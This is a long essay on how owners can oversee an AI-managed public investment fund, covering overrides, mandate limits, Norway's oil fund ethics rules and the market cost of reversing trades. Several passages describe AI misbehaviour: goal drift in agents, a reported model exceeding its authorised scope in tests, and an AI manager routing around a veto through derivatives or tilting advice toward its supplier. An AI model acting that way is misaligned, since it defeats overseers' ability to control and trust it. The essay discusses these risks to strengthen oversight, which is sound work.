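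One of Rost's conditions is useful much sooner. An override should require only abilities that its holder has. The minister can find out whether the AI manager read the right company's accounts, whether a trade broke a limit in the mandate, or whether a government has just imposed sanctions on the company. She can't reliably find out whether Company A's shares are overpriced. An override that covers only questions like the first three would remain usable even if the AI manager became much better at investing than anyone in the ministry. Rost also cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that emergency powers tend to become normal and to expand, so the limit would need enforcing.

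Requiring approval for every trade creates a different problem. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation that can let either a person or an AI decide. The AI's choices are closer to what the organisation wants, but the organisation also needs the person to make the effort to learn about the options. When that effort matters, the organisation becomes more likely to leave the decision with the person and to spend less on making the AI reliable. It may even choose a biased AI. The opposite danger is that people who rely on an AI system "fall asleep at the wheel" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2020).

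So the problem of effort moves from the manager to the people who check it. An approver who sees 1,000 proposals a day and finds one fault a month will soon stop reading closely, and will stop sooner as the system improves. The fund could test its approvers by including a few deliberately faulty proposals and counting how many they catch. It could also send them fewer proposals. Caputo suggests human sign-off for very large shifts when an AI allocates resources. For a fund, that might mean any plan to sell more than five days' trading volume in one company, which would include the $3 billion sale of Company A but not most daily trades.

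### Setting limits and staying out of them

A mandate sets in advance which decisions the owner will accept. Aghion and Tirole quote Herbert Simon's 1951 definition of authority, in which a worker obeys the boss only within an "area of acceptance". In a fund the roles are reversed, and the owner accepts whatever the manager decides within the mandate's limits. Bengt Holmström, and later Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek, studied how wide such limits should be when the boss can't tie the subordinate's pay to results.

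Suppose the right size for the fund's holding in Company A is equally likely to be any figure from zero to $30 billion. The AI manager can work out the right figure but always holds $4 billion more, because its objective understates how hard the shares are to sell. An owner who ignored the AI and fixed the holding at $15 billion would be wrong by $7.5 billion on average. Leaving the AI entirely free would cut the average error to $4 billion.

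A cap of $26 billion does better still. It changes nothing when the right holding is below $22 billion. Above that, the AI manager stops at $26 billion and is off by $2 billion on average, which brings the overall average error down to about $3.5 billion. A tighter cap of $20 billion raises the average error to nearly $4.1 billion, slightly worse than having no cap, because it often stops the AI manager from using what it has worked out.

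The owner in this example could instead let the AI manager choose and then subtract $4 billion each time. A human manager would soon notice and start asking for $8 billion too much, which is the usual reason for setting limits and never interfering inside them. The subtraction would work with an AI manager that doesn't adjust to its owner in this way. But an error that occurs every time is a fault in the objective, and the owner can correct it for all companies at once by changing the mandate. An override inside the limits makes sense only when the owner knows something about the trade that the AI manager doesn't.

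### What happened when people overruled algorithms

Much of the evidence comes from retailers, because many already let staff override automated decisions. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe how algorithms set most prices at the online retailer Zalando, while managers monitor them and step in when they disagree.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, studied a chain that sells car parts. A tool flagged products for removal from particular stores, and the chain's merchants could overrule it and keep them. For 4,397 products, the chain followed the tool in a randomly chosen 15% of stores and the merchants in the rest. Comparing the two groups showed that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

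Merchants lost money by keeping products whose sales were mature or declining, but their overrides raised profits for products whose sales were still growing. A likely reason is that a tool has little sales history to use for a new product, while a merchant who talks to customers has extra information. By the same reasoning, an override at a fund would be most useful after an unprecedented event or for a newly listed company.

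Ministers sometimes know things that an AI manager doesn't, such as which company will win a defence contract next month. This is an awkward reason to give them an override, because many countries' insider-dealing laws restrict trading on such information, and other investors would have good reason to distrust a fund that acted on it.

People also do badly when they depart from an investment rule. In *Why Retail Investors Find it Tough to Beat the Market*, Greenblatt (2012) compared two kinds of account at his own firm, both investing from the same formula-ranked list of shares. Some clients picked from the list and chose when to trade, while others let the firm buy and sell on a fixed schedule. Over two years, the clients who made their own choices earned 59.4% after expenses and those on the schedule earned 84.1%, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies returned 62.7%.

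According to Greenblatt, clients who managed their own accounts avoided companies with well-known troubles, many of which turned out to be the biggest winners. These clients also gave up on the plan after losses and bought more after gains. The best self-managed account belonged to someone who bought shares at the start and never traded again. A minister would be tempted to make the same mistakes, since journalists question her when a company has bad news or the fund has a poor year.

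This comparison is much weaker evidence than the car-parts experiment. Clients chose their own type of account, and more than 90% chose the automatic one, so those who managed their own money were an unusual minority. Greenblatt also had an interest in selling the automatic service. LeCompte compared the automatic accounts from May 2009 to June 2011 with two index funds, one that holds large companies in equal amounts and one that holds small companies. The formula did not materially outperform either. The gap between the two groups of clients could still reflect bad timing by those who chose for themselves, but it is weak evidence of whether the formula was any good.

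The stock-selection test, in which a group of AI agents did worse when human analysts were added, weakly supports the same conclusion. None of these studies involved politicians. The merchants and the private investors wanted to make money and still did worse on average, so an owner with other aims would probably do even worse. But the merchants could overrule the tool routinely, and an owner who had to justify each override in public might choose the cases more carefully.

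### When an override pays for itself

An owner can judge most trades correctly and still lose money by overriding the AI manager. Suppose the owner questions 100 trades, of which 10 are errors that would each cost the fund $100 million and 90 are sound. If the owner judges four out of five of each kind correctly, it stops 8 of the errors and saves $800 million. It also stops 18 of the sound trades, which costs the fund $60 million each in lost gains, or $1.08 billion. The fund ends up $280 million worse off than if the owner had never intervened.

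Sound trades outnumber errors nine to one, so wrongly overriding even a small share of them adds up. With 8 errors caught, the owner loses money overall after more than about 13 wrong overrides. A wrong override loses $60 million and a right one saves $100 million, so an override is worthwhile only if the chance that the trade is an error exceeds 37.5%. Only 8 of this owner's 26 overrides, or 31%, are right.

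The result depends a good deal on the assumptions. Each row below changes one assumption from the first case and compares the outcome with never overriding.

| Case | Errors stopped | Sound trades stopped | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner judges correctly four times in five | 8 of 10 | 18 of 90 | −$280 million |
| AI manager makes half as many errors | 4 of 5 | 19 of 95 | −$740 million |
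| AI manager makes twice as many errors | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 | +$640 million |
| One of the errors stopped would have cost $1 billion | 8 of 10 | 18 of 90 | +$620 million |
| Two people must agree, each judging independently | 6.4 of 10 | 3.6 of 90 | +$424 million |
| Overrides only for faults that anyone can check | 4 of 10 | 1 of 90 | +$340 million |

The numbers are invented, but they show which facts matter. An override is most valuable when the AI manager is new and makes many errors, and it can become a burden as the system improves, even if the owner's judgement doesn't get worse. An override that made sense in the first year should therefore come up for renewal. The best argument for having an override is the possibility of one enormous error, which favours a power to stop very large or strange trades over a power to review ordinary ones.

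Requiring two people to agree to an override helps because they will rarely both misjudge the same sound trade. The gain in the table depends on the two being independent. Two ministers from the same party who have both had dinner with Company A's chairman would give little more protection than one minister. Aghion and Tirole also note that an organisation can make intervention harder by dividing authority among several superiors who must agree unanimously.

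The last row applies Rost's condition that the holder of an override must be competent to use it. It assumes that four of the ten errors are plain ones, such as wrong data or a broken limit, and that the owner mistakes a sound trade for a faulty one only once. The owner lets the other six errors through but still does much better than in the first case. The restriction to plain errors is hard to keep to, because a minister who wants to save Company A will look for a fault in the data.

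In practice, nobody would have such clean figures. After the minister blocks the remaining $2.1 billion of sales, the fund still holds those shares. With a daily volatility of 2%, their price could easily be 20% higher or lower after 100 trading days for reasons unrelated to the override. That gain or loss of about $420 million is seven times the assumed cost of a wrong override. If Company A's shares happened to rise, the minister would claim that she had been right.

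Rare overrides make this worse, because at two a year it would take 13 years to collect the 26 cases in the example. An auditor therefore can't judge from results whether an owner uses the power well. The auditor has to look at the reasons the owner recorded at the time and check whether the fault the owner named was really there.

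## Changing the constraints or the objective

When a mistake comes from the fund's rules, or from how the AI manager applies them, the owner has to correct it by changing the mandate, the first step of the intervention ladder. A careful owner first states the fault, then decides whether to change a constraint, the benchmark or the objective, and has engineers translate the new text into a form the AI manager can execute. The owner then tests the new version, phases it in and checks that the fund behaves as intended.

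### Stating the fault and choosing what to change

If the owner thinks the fund holds too much of Company A, a rule aimed only at that holding would in effect be an order to sell. The owner needs to find the error that led to the holding. Suppose the AI manager assumes it could sell any stake within a few days, when carefully selling its whole stake in Company A would take about four years. That error probably affects other large holdings too, so a general rule can correct it. Before changing the rules, the owner should also write down what would count as success, for example that the fund could sell 90% of its shares within a year without moving prices much.

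Kurz, Magg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management*, offer a way to locate such a fault. A principal-agent problem arises when one party acts for another and the two differ in what they know or want. In wealth management the problem is nested, because a client instructs a manager who instructs an AI system. The client may fail to disclose a need, the manager may mistranslate it, or the system may not follow its instructions.

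A public fund has a similar chain, from the owner through the board and its engineers to the AI manager. If the owner never mentioned that the fund might have to sell large stakes quickly, it should amend the mandate. If the mandate did mention this and an engineer left it out when setting up the AI, the mandate doesn't need to change, and amending it would only produce two rules on the same subject.

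A constraint is a good way to rule out an outcome that the owner won't accept whatever the expected return, such as owning more than 25% of a company. Anyone can check whether the fund complies. But a 25% cap still allows a stake of 24.9%, which may be almost as hard to sell.

An owner who wants the fund to hold something different even when the manager has no opinion can change the benchmark, which is usually the most powerful change. The Norwegian government attributes about 97% of the value of the country's fund to money paid in and the return on the finance ministry's benchmark. The remaining 3% or so comes from the manager's departures from that benchmark.

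Changing the objective suits a manager that weighs two things wrongly. Suppose the AI manager expects money in Company A to earn 0.6% a year more than money elsewhere, and its objective subtracts a charge for holdings that are hard to sell. For a holding of H billion dollars, the manager's score in billions of dollars a year is

0.006H − cH²,

where c sets how heavily the objective penalises size. The score is highest when H = 0.006/(2c). With c at 0.0001, the best holding is $30 billion, and doubling c cuts it to $15 billion. The same change would reduce other holdings according to how hard each is to sell, which a cap can't do. The danger is that a small slip has a large effect. If an engineer typed 0.001 instead of 0.0001, the best holding would be $3 billion, and the AI manager would start selling $27 billion of shares.

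### Getting the text into the system

Engineers can give an AI manager a new mandate by changing its written instructions, changing the numerical limits in its software, or retraining the underlying model.

Written instructions are the easiest to read. A language model could receive the same words that parliament approved, and a journalist could check its instructions against the approved text. But written instructions leave gaps. A rule against "companies with serious labour abuses" doesn't settle whether a supplier's abuses count, or whether a case from ten years ago does. Kurz and colleagues warn that a system may silently fill such gaps with defaults it learned in training. Looser mandates leave more gaps. IPE reports that an expert panel in Norway recommended managing the fund more flexibly so that it could handle non-financial risks. An AI manager with that freedom would have to guess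 more often what the ministry meant.

The style of the instructions may matter less than the checks around them. Kurz and colleagues gave one AI model the same tasks in ordinary professional prose and in two more formal versions. With each version, the model reached the specified decision in all 32 cases. Because it always had calculators and a simulated approval step, and each case ran only once per version, the result doesn't show that prose alone is enough. The lead author's institute also publishes the journal in which the study appeared.

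An instruction can also have almost no effect. In *Inside the Trading Loop*, Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a trading system in which one AI agent scores company news and another scores the economy. A conventional program then combines the scores with market data and sets the portfolio. The program picks its ten target shares by recent price gains alone. The news score has a nominal weight of 15% in a composite score, which only slightly affects how much of each share to hold.

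An owner who told the news agent to avoid Company A would therefore shrink the holding slightly at most. Jia and colleagues designed the system this way so that an agent's reports could affect money only through fixed fields. They also found that a shorter reply format made reports easier for the program to read but could change what the agents recommended. So an engineer can alter investment decisions without meaning to change the policy.

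Numerical limits are more dependable than instructions in words. Many funds use an optimiser, a conventional program that searches for the best-scoring portfolio within given limits. If someone enters a 25% cap correctly, the program won't propose 26%. The risk is then that someone makes a mistake when turning the words into numbers.

Kurz and colleagues simulated eight decisions under four invented mandates and altered the optimiser's inputs. Leaving out the client's debts led to two portfolios without enough cash, and leaving out the manager's resources led to two plans that the manager couldn't staff. Entering the wrong weights changed the other four decisions. The optimiser followed its instructions in all eight cases. In the last four it also broke no limits, so a compliance check would have found nothing wrong. The exercise is too small and artificial to show how often this happens,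 but it shows why checking limits isn't enough.

Some mandates are easy to put into numbers. Norway's coal rule allows the fund to exclude companies that mine more than 20 million tonnes of coal a year or have more than 10,000 megawatts of coal-fired capacity (Tveitdal, 2026, *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*). More than 70 companies are excluded under it. The climate rule, introduced in the same year, covers "unacceptably high" greenhouse gas emissions but sets no threshold, and only four companies are excluded under it. The difference may partly reflect what the two rules target, but an AI manager would need someone to decide what "unacceptably high" means. A body outside the system should make that decision and supply a list of companies to exclude.

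Retraining adjusts the model's parameters, typically using examples of the decisions it should make. It might correct behavior that instructions can't. But it leaves no text that a member of parliament could compare with the mandate, and it may change how the model behaves on matters the owner never mentioned. If the fund rents a commercial model, the supplier would probably have to do the work. An owner should try instructions and limits first, and keep the old version in case the new one is worse.

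### Whether AI agents keep to a new mandate

The closest evidence comes from tests of investment tasks such as *FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026), which gave nine language models problems based on a group of 30 large American companies. Three kinds of problem resemble work under a changed mandate: finding the best portfolio within limits, spotting which limits a portfolio breaks, and proposing trades that bring it back within them.

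The models tried each kind without help, with procedures and small programs people wrote, and with procedures the models wrote for themselves. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and leave out one model that scored zero on everything.

| Task | No help | Written by people | Written by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best portfolio within limits | 0.148 | 0.505 | 0.127 |
| Spotting broken limits | 0.597 | 0.775 | 0.651 |
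| Trades to restore compliance | 0.438 | 0.558 | 0.478 |

The models were much better at noticing a broken limit than at building a portfolio within the limits. Help from people more than tripled the score on the hardest task, while the models' own procedures slightly lowered it. One reason is that language models copy numbers badly. The covariance matrix, which records how share prices move together, has 900 entries for 30 companies and would have 49 million for a fund with 7,000. A model that retypes the entries gets some of the last digits wrong, which changes the answer.

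The study included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, so scores would probably be higher now. The software around the model also made a large difference. When Bek and colleagues repeated the test with other agent software, the average risk-management score with human-written help rose from 0.486 in the main test to 0.785. An owner who changes a limit should therefore have people write and test the procedure for applying it.

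These tests stopped after at most 12 rounds of work. A fund's manager would follow a mandate for years, and after a change its notes, past decisions and holdings would still reflect the old one. In 2025, Arike and colleagues studied "goal drift", a gradual departure from an assigned goal, in language-model agents. Engineers could reduce the risk of drift by clearing the AI manager's memory when the mandate changes, though the manager would also lose useful knowledge. Auditors could repeat the same test cases every month to see whether the answers move back towards the old rules.

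Even the newest models can fail to stay within their limits. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A model that complies in tests may also break its limits in deployment. A conventional program outside the AI manager should therefore check every order against the hard limits and refuse those that break them.

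### Testing, phasing in and checking

Simulated runs can show which trades a draft mandate would change and expose errors in its translation, but testers shouldn't use them to predict profits. When Jia and colleagues reconstructed their system's past trading, the reconstructed return was 25.8 percentage points higher than the return in the broker's record of their practice account over the same dates. Part of the gap came from a period when the account made no trades and from leftover holdings that the reconstruction didn't have.

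Invented cases should focus on points where the old and new texts lead to different decisions. In Jia and colleagues' system, the AI agents changed the portfolio most on days when a score was close to one of the thresholds that set the cash reserve. For a 25% ownership cap, the testers might try stakes of 24%, 25% and 26%. They should also include a stake that grows without a trade. If the fund owns 24.5% of a company that buys back and cancels 3% of its shares, the fund's stake rises to about 25.3%. The mandate has to state whether the AI manager must then sell, and how soon.

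The testers also need cases the mandate doesn't cover. In Kurz and colleagues' simulation, the system waits when it lacks information it needs. A fund can't always wait safely, because prices move and pausing the sale of Company A is a decision to keep the shares. The mandate should therefore name a default, such as continuing trades already under way and starting no new ones until the board answers.

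After the tests, the new version could run beside the old one for a month without trading, then manage $10 billion, and later the whole fund. This would catch mistakes such as the misplaced zero before they affected most of the money, but it wouldn't reveal much about selling the stake in Company A, because a small part of it is much easier to sell than all of it.

Checks have to cover what the fund owns as well as what the AI manager intended. Jia and colleagues' system aimed for ten shares but could end up with more, because partial sales left remnants. A fund that banned Company A might still own it through an investment company or a derivative, a contract whose value follows the share price.

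The approval should also have a limited scope. In the simulation by Kurz and colleagues, an approval counts only for the current version of the evidence. A public fund could apply the same rule to the mandate, the code and the model together. If the supplier updated the model, the board would have to repeat the tests before the new version could trade.

### What it costs to exclude Company A

An exclusion is easy to write into a mandate, but its cost depends heavily on the benchmark. Suppose the owner bans a class of companies that includes Company A. Let w be the company's weight in the benchmark, R_b the benchmark's return and R_A the company's return. A fund that drops Company A and spreads the money over the other shares in proportion earns (R_b − wR_A)/(1 − w). Its difference from the benchmark is

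w/(1 − w) × (R_b − R_A).

Suppose Company A makes up 3% of both the fund and its benchmark. A share with a daily volatility of 2% has a yearly volatility of about 32%, but part of that movement is shared with the market. If the gap between Company A's return and the benchmark's has a yearly volatility of 25%, excluding the company creates a tracking error of 0.03/0.97 × 25%, or about 0.77%. For a $1 trillion fund, that is about $7.7 billion in a typical year, roughly ten times the effect of the AI manager's plan to sell $3 billion of the shares.

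The $7.7 billion is a measure of uncertainty, not a fixed cost. The fund gains when Company A does worse than the benchmark and loses when it does better, and in about two years out of three the gain or loss would be smaller than $7.7 billion. Selling the shares also costs money, however they perform afterward.

One constraint can tighten another. If the mandate limits tracking error to 1%, excluding Company A leaves room for only about 0.63% from all other decisions, assuming that these are unrelated to Company A. (The squares of the tracking errors from the two sources add up to the square of the limit.) An AI manager might respond by buying shares in companies that resemble Company A. If the gap between their returns and Company A's has a volatility of 15%, replacing the whole stake with these shares reduces the tracking error from the exclusion to about 0.45%, or $4.5 billion. That would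 be sensible if the owner objected to the size of the stake, but if the objection was to how Company A treats its workers, the fund might now hold shares in competitors with the same practices.

Selling Company A looks like a costly ethical gesture under one benchmark but good risk control under another. A global index might give the company a weight of 0.1%. A fund with 3% of its money in the company already has a tracking error of about 0.73% against that index, and excluding the company would cut this to 0.025%, or about $250 million a year.

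If the owner removes Company A from the benchmark in one day, the fund still holds $30 billion of shares that have no benchmark weight. This immediately creates the 0.77% tracking error, and the AI manager may sell too fast in order to reduce it. The owner can avoid this by lowering the benchmark weight at the pace of the planned sale, which is 0.003 percentage points a day if the fund sells $30 million a day.

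### Norway's ethics rules, 2025 to 2026

Norway applied a general rule to a few companies, and a foreign government objected. Parliament has set ethical criteria for the fund since 2004. An independent body, the Council on Ethics, investigated companies and recommended whether to exclude them. The central bank's board made the decisions, usually following the council's advice, and ministers had no say in individual cases. After the fund had sold a company's shares, the council published its full reasoning.

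In the summer of 2025, the fund sold its shares in the American bulldozer maker Caterpillar and in five Israeli banks. The council had warned of an unacceptable risk that the companies were contributing to serious human-rights violations in Palestinian territories. The Trump administration protested against the Caterpillar sale. Weeks later, in November, parliament voted to pause all ethics-based sales until a review was complete. According to a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline, the government denied acting out of concern about upsetting the United States, where more than half of the fund's assets are.

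*Etisk forvaltning av oljefondet*, by the Norwegian trade union confederation LO, calls the November decision the most extensive change to the ethical framework since 2004. The Council on Ethics could no longer recommend exclusion and could only advise the fund to use its influence as a shareholder or to lift earlier exclusions. Its assessments went to the fund's operating arm instead of the central bank's board, and the fund did not sell its shares in any company on ethical grounds during the pause. In *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025*, the council says that it kept the same threshold for reporting a company but that the interim rules prevented it from publishing its risk assessments.

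The Norwegian government appointed a review committee on 7 November 2025, and the committee delivered its report on 15 October 2026, according to the government's *Utvalg som skal vurdere det etiske rammeverket for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2026). Svein Gjedrem, a former governor of the central bank, chaired the committee.

The committee wants the council to keep assessing companies but stop recommending what to do about them. The central bank would decide that, and would normally try to influence a company before excluding it. The ban on makers of nuclear weapons would no longer cover companies from allied countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. The committee would also let financial considerations outweigh ethical ones in some cases, but leave the coal and climate rules unchanged.

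Before the report came out, civil society groups feared that the fund would stop publishing its reasons for excluding companies, partly because the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had said that such openness posed dilemmas. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), published by one committee member's university, reports that the committee wants the names of excluded companies and the reasons to remain public. But when the bank chooses to talk to a company instead, the discussions could last for years, and the public might not learn what the council had found. A drafter should name who publishes the findings and set a date by which they must appear, even if the fund hasn't sold its stake.

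Both sides say they want to keep politics out of the fund. The council's chair, Svein Richard Brandtzæg, argues that the old arrangement took politics out of exclusions because it was thorough, predictable and open. He will resign if the government adopts the proposals, according to ABC Color's *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza* (2026). In News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026), Hans Andreas Limi of the right-wing Progress Party welcomes the proposals and says the fund should not be "an instrument of foreign policy".

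The committee's supporters have a reasonable point about scale. Stoltenberg told Reuters that ten companies now make up more than 20% of the value of the fund's shares, so a single decision matters more than it used to. If a rule excluded a group of companies with a 20% weight, and the gap between their return and the benchmark's had a volatility of 15%, the tracking error would be 3.75%. On a $1 trillion fund, that is $37.5 billion in a typical year. The size of a decision is a reason to make it carefully, but it doesn't settle who should make it. Moving the choice to the central bank gives it both the financial and the ethical decision, and the outside body loses its main way of putting pressure on the bank.

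In an AI-run fund, a separate body should decide which companies to exclude and give the AI manager a list that it can't edit. If the manager could choose between excluding a company and staying invested, it would be deciding how far its own constraints applied.

The pause also exposes a gap in the usual procedure. According to Realtid's *Norska oljefonden kan få investera i kärnvapen efter förslag om regeländring*, parliament is expected to vote in the middle of 2027, after a public consultation and a ministry proposal in the spring. By then the review will have taken well over a year and a half, whereas suspending the old rules took only weeks. A suspension changes what the fund may do, as an amendment does, so a law that requires consultation before an amendment should also put conditions on a suspension, such as an expiry date and a list of cases already under way. Norway's pause covered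 every company, but it followed a dispute about a few. That timing doesn't prove the motive the government denied, but it would justify close scrutiny under the test for disguised orders.

### Who can bend a mandate change

Company A's chairman has little reason to lobby for a single trade if he can influence the benchmark. Switching from a global index that gives his company a 0.1% weight to a national one that gives it 3% would raise the fund's benchmark holding of its shares from $1 billion to $30 billion. The change might appear in a technical annex on index rules, which few members of parliament would read. Companies also have reason to lobby over definitions. If a ban covers companies that earn more than 30% of their revenue from coal, a company at 31% has a strong interest in how the text defines revenue. The owner should publish who asked for each change of wording.

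Foreign pressure is harder to judge because giving in may be good for the fund's beneficiaries. The Norwegian government's *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026) warns that others may see the fund as an expression of the country's foreign policy and react. According to Devdiscourse's *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad*, central bank governor Ida Wolden Bache said that some practices might strengthen confidence in the fund at home but weaken its position abroad.

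Suppose the illustrative fund has $500 billion in a country that threatens a 2% levy, which would cost the fund $10 billion. If excluding Company A raises the chance of the levy by five percentage points, the expected cost is $500 million. The owner could reasonably decide that the exclusion isn't worth that. But the calculation leaves out the risk of further threats, which are likely if the first one succeeds. The owner should write the estimate down before it decides and publish it once the danger has passed, so that voters can tell a financial judgement from a favour.

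Whoever translates the mandate into weights may have the least visible influence on the fund. In Kurz and colleagues' simulation, wrong weights changed decisions without breaking any limit. An engineer who wanted to protect Company A could slightly lower the penalty on hard-to-sell holdings and still pass every compliance check. To catch this, two teams could translate the mandate separately, and an auditor could compare the resulting trades. The teams would need different employers, because staff of the same supplier share its interests.

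The weights can also favour the manager itself. Kurz and colleagues openly include the manager's interests in the objective, arguing that these interests shape the service anyway and that a reviewer can then see them. In six of their eight cases, the declared weights led to a more expensive service than the one best for the client. In those cases the client gave up between €1,178 and €2,264, and the manager gained between €3,062 and €10,381. A public fund could ask its AI supplier for the same disclosure. If the supplier charges for computing time, for instance, an objective that rewards more frequent analysis would raise its income.

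The manager is often also the owner's chief adviser on the mandate. In February 2026 Norway's finance ministry asked the central bank about geopolitical risk and the growing weight of a few companies in the fund's index. The bank replied on 1 September with a letter, *Geopolitisk risiko og konsentrasjonsrisiko i aksjeindeksen for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (Norges Bank Investment Management, 2026), which recommended broad diversification and advised against caps. The bank knows the portfolio better than anyone, and its advice may well be right, but it has an interest in the answer because a cap restricts what it may do. Publishing the letter lets others dispute the advice.

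The manager can gain influence over its overseers in other ways. During the dispute over Israeli companies, the central bank planned to share its new AI monitoring tools with the ethics council, according to European Pensions' *Norges Bank strengthens coordination with Council on Ethics amid Israeli scrutiny*. The tools would probably help the council catch more cases, but if it came to rely on them, the bank's choices about what they look for would influence which companies the council investigated. An earlier Norwegian government went further and proposed closing the council and moving its work into the fund's operating arm. News in English reported that parliament's finance committee, including members from the governing parties, unanimously opposed this.

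An AI manager would make the adviser's conflict of interest harder to see. The owner needs the AI manager to simulate how it would trade under a draft mandate, because no other model would predict its trades as well, but doesn't need its opinion of the draft. An auditor can compare the simulated trades with what the fund later does, but can't easily tell whether the AI manager recommended a loose limit because it suited the beneficiaries or the supplier, or because such advice was common in its training data. The board should take advice on the draft from people outside the fund and the supplier, and ask the AI manager only for predictions that someone can check.

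## Blocking or reversing a single trade

Writing and testing a new mandate can take months, so an owner who learns that the AI manager has misread Company A's accounts and is selling its shares needs a faster remedy, an override. There are four kinds of override, and a statute should set separate conditions for each because they differ in what they cost and in who else has to agree.

### Four ways to stop a trade

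A hold delays an order while someone checks it, and a veto blocks it. A cancellation undoes a trade that the buyer and seller have agreed to but not yet settled. Settlement, when the shares and the money change hands, usually comes one or two business days after the trade. A reversal happens after settlement, when the fund can undo a sale only by buying the shares back.

Suppose the minister learns of the sale of Company A shares at the end of the thirtieth trading day, when the fund has already sold $900 million of them.

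| Act | What it reaches on day 30 | Who else must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Each coming day's $30 million, while it lasts | Nobody outside the fund |
| Veto | The remaining $2.1 billion | Nobody outside the fund |
| Cancellation | The last day or two of sales, $30 million to $60 million | The buyers or the exchange |
| Reversal | Up to $900 million | New sellers, at a new price |

Cancellation hardly matters in a slow sale. It would matter more if the fund had sold its shares in one afternoon, but exchanges generally cancel only trades made at obviously wrong prices, and only if someone complains quickly.

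A hold costs the fund little. A five-day hold postpones $150 million of sales, and if the share price falls 5% in the meantime, the fund loses $7.5 million. A statute can therefore let a fairly junior official impose a hold for any obvious fault. The hold should expire automatically, and the law should allow only one per trade. Otherwise a minister could renew it every week and in effect veto the trade without having to justify it.

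An order vetoing a trade should state how long the veto lasts and whether it covers derivatives. The AI manager's objective hasn't changed, so it will probably propose the same sale the next morning. It may also reach a similar result by another route, such as buying a derivative that gains value when Company A's shares fall. It could do this without intending to evade the veto, because an optimiser that can't make the best trade looks for the next best.

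Reversing a trade means making a new one. The investors who bought the $900 million of shares don't have to give them back, so the fund must find sellers, pay the current price and pay fees again. The law also treats the reversal as a new purchase. British takeover rules, for example, generally require an investor whose purchases take it to 30% of a company's votes to make an offer for all the other shares. The AI manager's sales have cut the fund's stake from 30% to 29.1%. If Company A were British and the fund bought back every share it sold, it might have to bid for the rest of the company, worth $70 billion.

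### What a reversal costs

Large orders move prices against the trader, an effect known as market impact. When a trader splits a large order into many small ones, the total impact roughly follows a square-root rule:

impact = σ × √(Q/V),

where σ is the share's daily volatility, Q is the size of the order and V is the value of the shares that investors trade in a day. An order four times as large moves the price only twice as far. The sale of Company A equals ten days' trading, so Q/V is 10. The square root of 10 is about 3.16, so the sale pushes the price down by about 6.3%.

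The first shares sell near the original price, so the fund loses less than 6.3% on average. If the price falls along the same square-root curve during the sale, the average discount is two-thirds of the final one, or 4.2%, which is about $126 million on $3 billion. *Slow decay of impact in equity markets* (2019) uses the same two-thirds figure for the average cost of trading, assuming that the impact later fades completely. Once the price has recovered, buying the shares back pushes it up by 6.3% and costs about another $126 million. The fund then holds the same shares as at the start and has lost about $250 million.

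Trading costs rise faster than the size of the order. Selling the first $900 million costs about $21 million, and selling the remaining $2.1 billion costs about $106 million. A veto on day 30 therefore saves about $106 million, while buying back the first $900 million costs roughly another $21 million. Ordinary price movements could matter more than either figure. With a daily volatility of 2%, the price could easily rise or fall by 11% in 30 days, which would change the cost of buying back the $900 million by about $100 million.

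How far the price recovers depends on why the fund sold. According to the theory in *Slow decay*, the price stays down if the seller was right about the company and recovers fully if the seller had no special information. The study found that, on average, about four-fifths of the impact remained at the next day's close and about half after 50 days. A sale caused by a misplaced decimal point contains no information about Company A, so its impact should fade completely. An owner who waits to reverse such a sale therefore loses the chance to buy back cheaply.

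Selling and buying back the $3 billion would cost about $63 million in total if the fund could start buying immediately, at the price its own sales had depressed, and if the rule applied to the purchase separately. If half the impact had already faded, the cost would be about $158 million. The fund could not achieve the lower figure in practice, because buying that much takes months and the price would recover in the meantime.

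If the owner announced that the purchase only corrects an error and doesn't reflect a view of Company A's value, the price would probably still move almost as much. *The "double" square-root law* (2025), which uses Tokyo data that identify individual traders, presents evidence that market impact is mechanical, meaning that it comes from the trading itself. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) found the same square-root curve after assigning real trades to 20 invented traders. An announcement could even raise the cost, since sellers who knew that the fund had to buy would hold out for a higher price.

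The square-root shape is well established, but the $126 million is a rough estimate. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, tracked every trading account in all liquid Tokyo shares over eight years and found that the shape held for individual shares and individual traders. The average multiplier in the formula was 0.84 instead of 1, which would lower the cost of the sale to about $107 million. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, estimated a multiplier between 0.34 and 0.69 for Apple shares, which would put the cost between $43 million and $87 million. That study covers one company over nine months, and Vasaikar had to guess which trades belonged to the same order.

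The sale of Company A is also far larger than the orders behind the best American evidence. *Beyond the square root* (Zarinelli, Treccani and colleagues, 2014) studied almost seven million orders. Traders completed each one within a day, and each took less than 30% of the volume traded while it ran, so none could exceed about a third of a day's volume. The fund wants to sell ten days' worth. The paper also found that a logarithmic curve, which flattens more for large orders, fits better than the square root. On that evidence, $126 million may be too high.

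The formula could instead underestimate the price fall if the AI manager sold quickly. It leaves out time, so it gives the same 6.3% for a sale spread over 100 days as for one completed in an afternoon. According to *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021), the formula holds only when a trader goes neither too fast nor too slowly and takes a small enough share of the volume. Selling ten days' volume in an afternoon breaks both conditions, so the formula is least reliable for the kind of sale that most needs an override, and the price would probably fall much more than 6.3%.

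### When there is no market to trade back in

A reversal also needs other investors to trade with. If the fund grew to own 80% of every company on a small country's stock exchange, its own orders would largely set the price of Company A, and it would have few buyers for a $3 billion sale in the first place. The AI manager would make few trades worth overriding, but it would still decide how to vote the fund's shares, whom to put on company boards and which companies receive new capital.

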